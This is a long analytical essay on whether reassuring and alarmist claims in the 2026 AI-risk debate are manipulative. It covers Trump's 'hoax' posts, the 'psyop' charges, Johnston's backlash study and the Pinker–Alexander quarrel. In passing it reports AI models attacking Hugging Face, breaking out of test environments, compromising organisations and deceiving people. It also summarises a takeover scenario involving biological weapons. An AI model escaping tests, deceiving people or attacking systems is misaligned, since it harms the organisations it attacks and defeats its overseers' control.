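A polemicist may leave out the other side's best arguments, but that defence works less well for the claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The claim is a factual prediction, and it is misleading because some delays might prevent far more deaths than they cause. Andreessen dismisses the risk of catastrophe by putting "existential risk" on a list of names for a demoralisation campaign, without estimating the risk or explaining why it is too small to matter.

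The manifesto does offer reasons for believing in technology, including the history of vaccines, electric light and rising living standards. These support hope about what AI could do, but to justify guilt about slowing it down, the manifesto would also have to compare the lives lost to a delay with the lives it might save. Jones published his first attempt at such a comparison the following month, and warned that the answer depends on numbers "that we cannot precisely quantify".

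## Calling the warnings a hoax in September 2026

In September 2026 President Trump went further than Andreessen's manifesto and called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. Anyone who says this is claiming both that the danger isn't real and that somebody made it up to fool people. The first claim could be right even if the second is wrong, and they need different evidence.

### A resignation, a podcast and six posts

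On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his seven-post thread had 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read the thread will be much smaller.

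Coxon's post said little that was new. Newton writes that it made no great impression on him at first, because other Anthropic employees had resigned over safety, including one in February. The post became harder to ignore when Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea.

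People also had recent reasons to take the warnings seriously. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations.

In an episode that week, David Sacks and his co-hosts on *All-In*, a podcast run by technology investors, suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with the threat that open-source AI posed to the big laboratories (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). "Psyop" is short for psychological operation, a military term for influencing what a target audience thinks and does. Sacks was Trump's AI "czar" for a year and now co-chairs the president's science council. He has also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. By 16 September he was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated"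 Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with six posts on his own network, Truth Social. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported that he called this hoax wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" and the inquiry into his links with Russia. He called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang during Huang's on-stage interview at an *All-In* conference, and told the audience on speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

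Trump's spokesman, Kush Desai, defended the president's dealings with the industry in milder terms. He told Axios that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" and that his open line to technology leaders had helped America extend its lead. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) shows that many of those opinions come from one circle. A second *All-In* host, David Friedberg, sits on the science council with Sacks, as do Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg.

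Trump's posts were also hard to reconcile with one another. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. But Trump had also included "all other things bad" in the hoax. If he had dismissed only the idea that robots will take over, he could consistently have said that AI companies do other kinds of harm.

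His administration had taken advanced AI seriously in the spring, too. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its skill at hacking, worried the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most powerful models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan, which allowed 90 days for a review, after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI. They objected to how long the review would take, an argument nobody would need if there were no danger to check for.

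### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and that an executive order issued the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use it. The accord's name therefore overstates any change of heart.

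The commitments were still about safety. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. In October the government's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". It also asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report incidents.

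Someone who thinks a takeover is science fiction could still want auditors and safety teams, because AI can help people hack and commit fraud. The report is harder to explain that way, because it is about whether developers can keep control of their models, which is what Coxon and Amodei were worried about. A government that was sure they had invented the problem would have little reason to study it.

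The accord doesn't prove that Trump disbelieved his own posts. He may have changed his mind, or his advisers may have persuaded him. With elections five weeks away, he may have wanted to be seen doing something about a technology that many voters disliked. Voluntary promises also suit a president who opposes regulation, because they make a law seem less urgent. On Noggle's account, the posts were manipulative only if Trump thought the fear he was dismissing was justified, and the accord is weak evidence that he did. It is better evidence of the indifference Klenk describes. Trump made a sweeping factual claim that his government didn't act on before or after, and in November he returned from talks with Xi Jinping saying that AI needed "joint guardrails".

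### Johnston's count of the backlash

By late September, a great many accounts on X were attacking people who warn about AI. Tyler Johnston, who leads the Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind these accounts in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published on 25 September in the group's outlet, Model Republic.

Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches that found more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts pushing the same story. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One described effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much of the work on AI safety, as a "doomer cult". Another linked AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked METR. All nine had existed before but became much more common straight after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay on slowing down probably explains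 the interest in METR.

Johnston found that an overlapping group of accounts had written or amplified much of this material. The group included the White House, *All-In*, Andreessen Horowitz and three political groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund; Innovation Council Action, which has ties to *All-In*; and Alliance for the Future. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston concluded that the charge of running a well-funded influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

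His analysis is useful for seeing who said what. It shows that officials, investors and lobbying groups with a stake in light regulation took an active part, most of them under their own names. It is much less reliable on how large a part they played, for several reasons.

Johnston searched for words associated with these attacks and then studied the accounts that used them most. That is a sensible way to find a campaign, but we learn little from it about everyone else who doubted the warnings. It might miss a computer scientist who wrote one careful post explaining why she found Coxon unconvincing. To work out what share of the scepticism came from industry, he would need something like a random sample of sceptical posts.

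The sorting adds some uncertainty to the totals, because AI tools can misfile a joke or a post that quotes an attack to criticise it. How much depends on how carefully a person checked the results. The choice of categories matters more than these errors. One of the nine lines is that existing liability law can serve in place of new regulation, which is an ordinary policy argument that people can make without dismissing anybody. Counting it alongside "doomer cult" makes the backlash look bigger and more abusive than it was.

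Some of the busiest accounts also had no known connection to the industry. Johnston acknowledges these, naming Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and Jim Stewartson, who attacks the warnings from the left as industry hype. It would be odd for AI companies to pay Stewartson to say that. Johnston also says that the groups warning about AI are numerous, well funded and deserve scepticism. But he campaigns against the industry's conduct and was writing about people who were attacking his allies, so readers should allow for that, as Newton asks his readers to allow for his fiancé.

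### Why similar timing isn't proof of a plan

The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when it starts to rain, many people in a street put up their umbrellas at once without copying one another. Coxon's thread was a similar shared prompt, and a very large one. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI grew more in importance to the public in that week than in the whole previous year. People who already disliked the AI safety movement would naturally have said so then, with or without instructions.

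They also had their arguments ready. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, each alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. In July 2026, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) made a similar charge on the conservative site Townhall. Someone who had read such articles could have repeated these charges the morning after Coxon resigned.

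Sacks's theory has the same weakness. He finds it suspicious that so many people raised the alarm together just before an election. But Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build AI would have alarmed many of them anyway. In July, two months before the supposed operation, more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had already endorsed slowing down. Anyone who accepts the umbrella explanation for one side has to consider it for the other.

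Other evidence could show coordination. If twenty people make the same unusual mistake on the same afternoon, they have probably copied it from somewhere. Contracts, invoices and briefing documents are stronger evidence, and Taylor Lorenz had some of these for the influencer campaign about China. Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (January 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Similar wording is stronger evidence than similar timing, but it isn't conclusive, because people on social media also copy one another without being paid.

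In November, Model Republic found that influencers had probably taken money to share articles, including attacks on "AI doomers", and that some of these campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action. The campaigns had run for over a year, so the finding makes it more plausible that somebody paid for part of the September backlash, though it doesn't show that anyone paid for any particular post.

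Even proven coordination would not be dishonest in itself. Political groups and charities plan their messages together all the time. It becomes a problem when they hide it, because an audience that hears twenty people agree will assume that each of them reached that view independently.

### What an attack on motives does

C. S. Lewis argued that you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain why he went wrong. He illustrated the mistake with an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father make a correct point about triangles and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Ezekiel concludes that he never needs to refute an argument again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what led him to the error.

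Attacking motives appeals to people arguing about AI because hardly anyone can judge whether researchers will learn to control a machine smarter than they are, but everyone has experience judging whether someone is trying to sell them something. Listeners may not notice that the easier question about motives has replaced the harder one about AI. Noggle could call even a true attack manipulative if the attacker knew it drew attention away from something more important.

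People who believe in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" can also dismiss next month's warning before they hear it. If more researchers speak up, believers can take that as evidence of how big the complex is. No testimony can count against a theory that treats every possible witness as part of the plot, which is a good reason not to trust it.

Calling the warnings a hoax also puts pressure on bystanders. A senator who worries about AI now risks looking like a dupe or, in Trump's words, a traitor. Basu describes a fear inside the laboratories that people will come to treat any warning about catastrophe as opposition to Trump. A Republican engineer might then keep quiet about a dangerous test result to avoid seeming to oppose him.

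#### When the money matters

Funding still matters, especially when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain laboratory is reckless. An insider then says it is reckless, and insiders say this nine times as often about reckless laboratories as about careful ones. The odds that the laboratory is reckless rise from 1:9 to 9:9, so the reader should now put the chance at 50 per cent. If she later learns that a rival paid the insider, and that he would have said the same thing whether or not the laboratory was reckless, she should disregard his statement and return to 10 per cent.

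She shouldn't lower her estimate of the risk to zero. Learning that a witness was paid removes a reason to believe him without giving a reason to believe the opposite. People who reason from "psyop" to "hoax" make this mistake, since even a real psyop could be about a real danger, just as governments have run expensive campaigns about the real dangers of smoking.

Funding also matters when people count how many groups hold a view, because ten groups with the same donor aren't ten independent opinions. Knowing who the donor is can also alert readers to look for omissions of the kind Breakey describes. Funding matters very little when a speaker offers evidence that others can check, because they can find any errors without knowing who paid for the work.

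### Applying this to "psyop"

Some of Coxon's claims do depend on his word. He told the public that neither company was "acting responsibly", and as a former insider he was asking people to trust his judgment, so it matters whether he had professional help and denied it. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, reported on 25 September that a public relations firm had helped him and that he had denied having help. If so, the denial counts against his candour, and he does badly on the question about disclosure.

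How bad it is depends on what the firm did and when. A man with tens of millions of views and many reporters contacting him may hire someone to handle the calls. Sacks's word "orchestrated" would be justified only if the firm had planned his resignation and written his posts.

Even if Coxon turned out to be an actor, however, a publicity campaign would not explain the rest of the alarm. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, when Anthropic was a small company with no Claude to sell, he guessed that a certain kind of AI system would kill us once it thought it could. OpenAI itself reported that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

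The people calling the warnings a trick also disagree about who gains from it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but we usually find people more believable when they say something that will cost them money. Those who call the panic a ploy by the big companies assume the opposite, that regulation would help these companies by hurting their smaller and open-source rivals. Regulation could do either, depending on the rules, so a critic has to say which rules he means. In 2025 Kwon, an OpenAI executive, was questioning who stood behind the safety groups, and within a year critics were accusing people in the same movement of working for OpenAI.

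Sacks himself invests in technology and has endorsed an operation that planned to spend more than $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda in the midterms. That makes his objection to well-funded campaigns strange, but it doesn't make him wrong about the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### Applying it to "the backlash is bought"

A reader who learns that Andreessen Horowitz and the White House were amplifying the backlash can reasonably stop treating the number of hostile posts as a sign of what ordinary people think. She still has to decide whether liability law is enough to keep AI companies careful, and knowing about the firm's investments won't help her do that. Johnston's reply may tempt her to ignore the backlash, for the same reasons that the original accusation was tempting.

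The attacks on METR show how to separate the two. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published a week after Trump's posts, compared AI safety experts to the disinformation researchers whom the foundation accuses of building a censorship industry. It objected that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Neither point bears on whether METR measures AI models correctly. The objection about RAND is especially weak, because it is hard to see why money from a government Trump runs would lead anyone to exaggerate a danger he calls a hoax.

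The foundation had a better point when it called METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator. According to Newton, Anthropic said that month that it had hired METR to investigate the incidents in which its models broke out. A company that chooses its own investigator can choose a lenient one, which is a good reason to read METR's work on Anthropic closely. Readers who did so in November found that METR disputed Anthropic's description of its own progress. It would be just as lazy to dismiss the foundation's point about independence because of who else was attacking METR that week.

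Johnston mostly avoids this error. He says the industry's part in the backlash has had too little attention, which is a fair complaint and doesn't imply that the critics are wrong. But "bought and paid for" is a claim about payment, and links between accounts don't establish it, so his readers could easily conclude more than he found.

### The best case for dismissing the warnings

People who distrust the warnings have better arguments than calling them a "psyop". They are right that the safety movement has money and uses it to persuade. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where advocates discussed how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, was on a panel about how to talk to ordinary people about catastrophe. Hashim and Irwin wrote that by October safety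 groups had become a major source of election money, while Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter.

The public heard about extinction so often in September partly because skilled people had been working on how to present the message. The picture of a few brave whistleblowers against a rich industry is therefore out of date. This doesn't make the message false, and people who expect a catastrophe can be expected to warn others. But anyone whose fear rose that month had reason to ask how much of the increase came from new evidence and how much from good presentation.

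The movement also has real ties to AI companies. Coxon had worked for two of them and Ladish for one, and Amodei runs a company that was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares. But Tech Policy Press notes that the AI safety community is international, comes from many disciplines and has "varying degrees of financial and professional interest" in the spread of AI. Some members would lose a fortune if development stopped and others would lose nothing, so it is difficult to find one motive that would make all of them invent the same danger.

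Trump's comparison with climate change was a bad example of a failed prediction, since most of the scientific evidence is against him, but there are better ones. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they didn't. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for fear that people would misuse it, then released it in full nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 thousands of people signed the letter asking for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since released many such models, and humanity has survived.

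This is a legitimate argument, because forecasters who keep raising false alarms deserve less trust, but how much less depends on what they forecast. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about fake news and spam, not extinction, and the 2023 letter asked for time without naming a date for disaster. A correct prediction of extinction would also never be counted, because nobody would be left to count it. If Hubinger's estimate for the next decade means about 10 per cent, he gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent gives humanity a 99.9 per cent chance, so surviving the decade would favour the sceptic only slightly, by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.9.

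Sceptics can fairly complain that this makes the warning very hard to refute. The best solution is to test smaller predictions, which can fail early enough for people to learn from the result. Safety researchers had long warned that capable models might deceive people and escape from tests. By September 2026 models had done both, which counts in the researchers' favour, though a model that escapes from a test is still far from being able to take over the world.

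Others criticised the September alarm without calling it a plot. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but described the ten days of conversation after Coxon's resignation as "absurd and irresponsible". In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argued that fear of superintelligence was leading to decisions that made AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026). His objection does not depend on whether people in the movement are sincere or paid. To answer it, safety advocates would have to show that the rules they want wouldn't concentrate AI in a few companies, or that the protection would justify the concentration.

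## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander: when a sceptic is accused of bad faith

Andreessen, Huang and Sacks all had money at stake when they argued against restraining AI. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has no evident commercial interest in AI. He does have a reputation to protect. He is best known for arguing that human life has been getting better, and in one of his books on that subject, *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he was sceptical about AI catastrophe. But most authors have a similar reason to defend their past work.

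In autumn 2026 Pinker quarrelled publicly with Scott Alexander, the blogger who rejects the theory that AI companies invented the danger. Alexander thought Pinker's arguments were wrong and his public writing on AI was "dishonorable". These are separate complaints, and there is much better evidence for the first.

### From a challenge to a long essay

The quarrel began with social media posts by Pinker. On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and offered to debate him anywhere, with a bet on the result.

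Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine Quillette. He said he would "delope", a duelling term for firing into the ground. He thought formal debates reward clever put-downs, reduce a complex issue to two sides and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He also apologised for any unintended offence.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker (2026) used the phrase as the first heading of his next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which appeared in Quillette on 23 November.

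Pinker and Alexander disagree about less than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it rather than ban it. Pinker's reassurance is only about extinction.

### The arguments about superintelligence

Pinker's first argument in the September letter was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until a machine knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

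Alexander answered that his case doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point machines will be smarter than us. He added that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets.

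Steady improvement alone doesn't prove that AI will pass us, because the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ rises for ever and never reaches 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to expect it to do so just below human ability. In mathematics, at least, such a limit no longer looks believable. He cites OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

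Pinker's point about experiments holds up better against this than the rest of his argument. An AI can prove a theorem without physical experiments, but someone has to grow and test a new pathogen. This matters for the scenario Pinker quotes in November, the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons. But by then the AI has covered the prairies with factories, so it has had plenty of opportunity to experiment. The need for experiments is a good reason to expect a catastrophe to take longer, but it is weaker evidence that none will happen. In November Pinker still held that intelligence is a mechanism and not an "elixir", as Robbins summarises his view.

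His second argument, made in *Enlightenment Now*, is that people who expect AI to seize power confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, he argued, but engineers needn't build the desire into a machine. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a machine could seek power without any desire to dominate. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of a 2022 debate about AI loved Pinker's books, but was "surprised and saddened" that he had argued about this for years without showing familiarity with the idea.

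Pinker could have attacked instrumental convergence directly. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) is a LessWrong post that does this. Arepo argues that the idea is too unclear to predict much and that the predictions it does make have a poor record. He also told readers that he was no expert, that he had recently spent 200 to 300 hours on technical AI safety work, and that he was making "educated guesses". A sceptic can be as dismissive of the conclusion as Pinker and still tell readers how much he knows.

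Pinker also calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns our bodies into paperclips. In his 2018 book he objected that such a machine would have to be brilliant enough to take over the world, yet too stupid to understand what its makers had meant. But a machine might understand perfectly what we want and not care, as a con man understands his victim. The paperclip story is also an easy target, because its inventors meant it as an illustration rather than a forecast. The philosopher Émile Torres complained that much of the book's chapter on existential threats was aimed at "a small village of straw men", in a passage quoted in *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now*. (The person who recommended Torres's critique there admitted not having read the book.) *AI 2027*, which Pinker criticised in November, was a fairer target, because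 his opponent had put his name to it.

Finally, Pinker distrusts numerical estimates of the risk. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five and at one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". He is right that nobody can calculate this probability the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire. However, a person who calls extinction preposterous is also estimating its probability, as very low, without saying how low.

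### Pinker's record on language models

Alexander's letter lists occasions when Pinker underestimated AI. He dates the first to 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

The second comes from 2022, when several researchers and writers argued by email about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and three others were more impressed by its blunders. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist in the second group, had shown that the models of the time could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander says he predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4, a later model, could add the trophies correctly.

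In 2023 Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander responded with a graph of how the technology has developed since then.

He was right to, but his summary of the record is a little unfair. He says that at each stage Pinker seemed to think it implausible that AI would get any smarter. A person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady progress. The doubt was still wrong by at least one common measure, since METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. An opponent also picked these examples, so they don't tell us how often Pinker has been right.

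These misses aren't independent either, because each came from the belief that making language models bigger wouldn't fix their basic faults. They are very good evidence against that belief, but much weaker evidence that Pinker is a bad judge of other things. Whether a very capable machine would want to harm us is a different question, and a chatbot's answers to questions about trophies can't settle it.

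### What Alexander called dishonourable

The second complaint is based on Pinker's social media posts. In another post on 20 September, Alexander said that Pinker's main contributions to the public debate had been "to say, or to boost other people saying" a series of insulting things: that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", that they are insensitive to those who worry about AI's present harms, that they are paranoid, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

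Pinker denied making personal attacks. He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him paranoid. He stood by calling the scenarios "preposterous", and said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. There is independent evidence that he bore Alexander no ill will. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, had rated Alexander's essays above 99 per cent of mainstream opinion pieces.

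The denial answers only part of the charge. Alexander had complained about insults to "us", meaning people who fear AI, and a writer can insult a group without naming any of its members. Pinker's distinction between ideas and people defends the word "preposterous", but it wouldn't defend a remark that someone is afraid because he is a man, which would be the same mistake Bulver's mother made.

Alexander's list has a serious weakness of its own, because it doesn't separate what Pinker wrote from what he only shared. Sharing a sneer is less bad than writing one, though a famous professor who shares it gives it a much larger audience. The list also paraphrases Pinker angrily, and it plainly exaggerates when it ends by accusing him of "every other dirty attack he can think of". To judge the charge, a reader would want to see each post, its date and whose words it contained. The timing may have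 made matters worse, since Johnston found that officials and industry groups were attacking the same people during those weeks.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which is at least as rude as anything in Pinker's letter. But before criticising Coxon's claims, Marcus defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative. He then distinguished what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what people inside the companies think, from what was outside Coxon's expertise.

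### Honest error, carelessness and bad faith

Nothing in the exchange suggests that Pinker doubts what he says. Alexander used a good test of sincerity on 15 October, when he defended the heads of AI companies by showing that they had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Pinker passes a similar test, since he was making these arguments in 2018, years before ChatGPT existed, and has repeated them to both friendly and hostile audiences. On Noggle's trickery account, a sincere speaker isn't a manipulator, however wrong he is. Alexander didn't accuse Pinker of lying, either. His word "dishonorable" describes how someone behaves in an argument, which can be bad even when the person is sincere.

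Sincerity isn't a complete defence, as the philosopher W. K. Clifford argued in 1877. He imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs. The owner reminds himself how many voyages it has survived, sincerely comes to believe it is safe, and lets emigrants sail in it. The ship sinks. Clifford held the owner responsible for their deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. He added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

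So there are three things that can lie behind a false reassurance:

- In an honest error, the speaker believes it and has taken reasonable care.
- In carelessness, he believes it but hasn't checked as he should have.
- In bad faith, he doesn't believe it, or he uses a method that he knows will mislead people.

It is reasonable to expect more care from a speaker when the stakes are higher and when others rely more on what he says. A man who tells his neighbour not to worry about AI needs to have read very little. Pinker needs to have read more, because he is addressing whether AI might kill everyone, and many of his vast readership will never look at the other side.

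Repeated failed predictions can turn an honest error into carelessness, but not into bad faith, because a forecaster can be wrong many times and believe himself every time. After the first miss he has learned something about his method, and he should tell his readers so and sound less sure. If he applies the same method with the same confidence and doesn't mention the miss, he is behaving rather like the shipowner.

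By that standard, Pinker was careless about language models by 2023, because he still treated a chatbot's blunders as a guide to its future after larger models had overcome earlier ones. The charge is weaker on extinction, because he has tested his views against capable critics, including in another email discussion that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. He also wrote a 52-minute reply, which a careless person doesn't usually do. Still, his readers noticed in 2022 that he had left out instrumental convergence, and this counted against him then because it was the main argument he needed to answer. If he shared remarks about his opponents' sex and private lives, those remarks fit Klenk's account of manipulation better than anything else he did, since they could win people over without helping them judge the danger.

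Clifford's second example applies to people who accuse sceptics of bad faith. On an imaginary island, a group of agitators sincerely believe that the teachers of a certain religion use unfair means to win over children, and they publish serious accusations against them. An inquiry clears the teachers and finds that the agitators could easily have learned the truth. Clifford thought the agitators had acted dishonourably even though they were sincere. Anyone who accuses a sceptic of bad faith needs evidence about the sceptic's conduct, not just a list of his mistakes.

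### Warnings whose dates have passed

The same rule applies to people who predict disaster. In about 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving, superhuman AI in about 2020, according to a collection of his early forecasts that the researcher Ben Garfinkel published in 2022. Neither happened. Yudkowsky was plainly sincere, so the failed forecasts don't make him a manipulator, and he has since disowned what he wrote in those years, as a careful person should. But when he tells readers that disaster is nearly certain, they are still entitled to know about those forecasts.

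Pinker's November essay gives Alexander's odds of extinction and then says that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the "modal (most likely) year" of the *AI 2027* forecasters. That was their most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but a reader could easily take it as the year in which they expected everyone to die. The passage that Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. A most likely year is also a weak prediction. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI won't arrive that year. Pinker does mention that the forecasters' median dates were later.

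The deadlines for most of the warnings of September 2026 haven't passed. Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026), who is more afraid of people using AI to oppress one another, recalls Amodei saying that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. That is the earliest deadline, and it passes in September 2027. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, Amodei could say that he described only a possibility, so the warning would be much easier to judge if he said now how likely he thinks it is.

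## Are both sides held to the same standard?

If Pinker's failed forecasts count against him, Yudkowsky's must count against him too. Charges of manipulation must also meet the same standard on both sides. The comparison starts with how the eight reassuring and dismissive messages do on the five questions.

| Message | False or misleading? | Does the speaker believe it or care? | Does the audience know who speaks and pays? | Reasons or pressure? | Does the emotion fit the evidence? |
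|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz: the black box problem is solved | False | Careless at best | Yes | A reason, but a false one | No |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Disputed in court | Unknown | Yes | Mostly bare assurance | Disputed |
| Anthropic: "not yet by a factor of 2" | Probably true, but left out how close it was | Probably believes it | Yes | Reasons | Slightly too calm |
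| Nvidia: nobody can stop AI | True of released models, doubtful for new ones | No sign of insincerity | Yes | Reasons | Partly |
| Build American AI's influencers: China is the threat | Misleading | Scripted; funders' beliefs unknown | Often not | Mostly pressure | Poorly |
| Andreessen: slowing AI is a form of murder | Misleading | Very likely believes it | Yes | Both, with a lot of guilt | The hope does, the guilt doesn't |
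| Trump: AI takeover is a hoax | Unsupported | Some evidence of indifference | Yes | Pressure | No |
| Pinker: AI extinction is preposterous | Some failed forecasts; extinction unsettled | Believes it, sometimes careless | Yes | Mostly reasons, plus alleged insults | Unsettled |

Nobody has shown that any of these speakers lied, though the lawsuits against OpenAI may produce evidence about one of them. Seven of the eight messages came from people or companies speaking under their own names. A rule requiring sponsors to identify themselves would have improved the videos about China but barely changed the other messages.

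Most of the messages stretch a reasonable point. Researchers had made progress on the black box problem, but the firm announced that they had solved it. Dally drew a conclusion about AI development in general from the fact that nobody can recall a model people have already downloaded. Andreessen concluded that any delay is murder from the point that better medicine could save millions of people. These messages are harder to answer than plain falsehoods because a critic who attacks one seems to be attacking the reasonable point too.

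The speakers go wrong in different ways. Andreessen is open and very likely sincere, but he appeals to guilt. Anthropic pressured no one but left out something readers would have wanted to know. Counting the bad answers in each row is therefore a poor way to judge who behaved worst.

The last column contains a lot of bad answers, but it is the least reliable column, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will fill in some of it differently. Andreessen Horowitz's answer doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, because the firm had no good evidence for its claim either way.

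All eight messages had drawn complaints, so they can't show how often reassurance misleads people. A fair comparison needs warnings that have drawn complaints too.

### Paying for warnings

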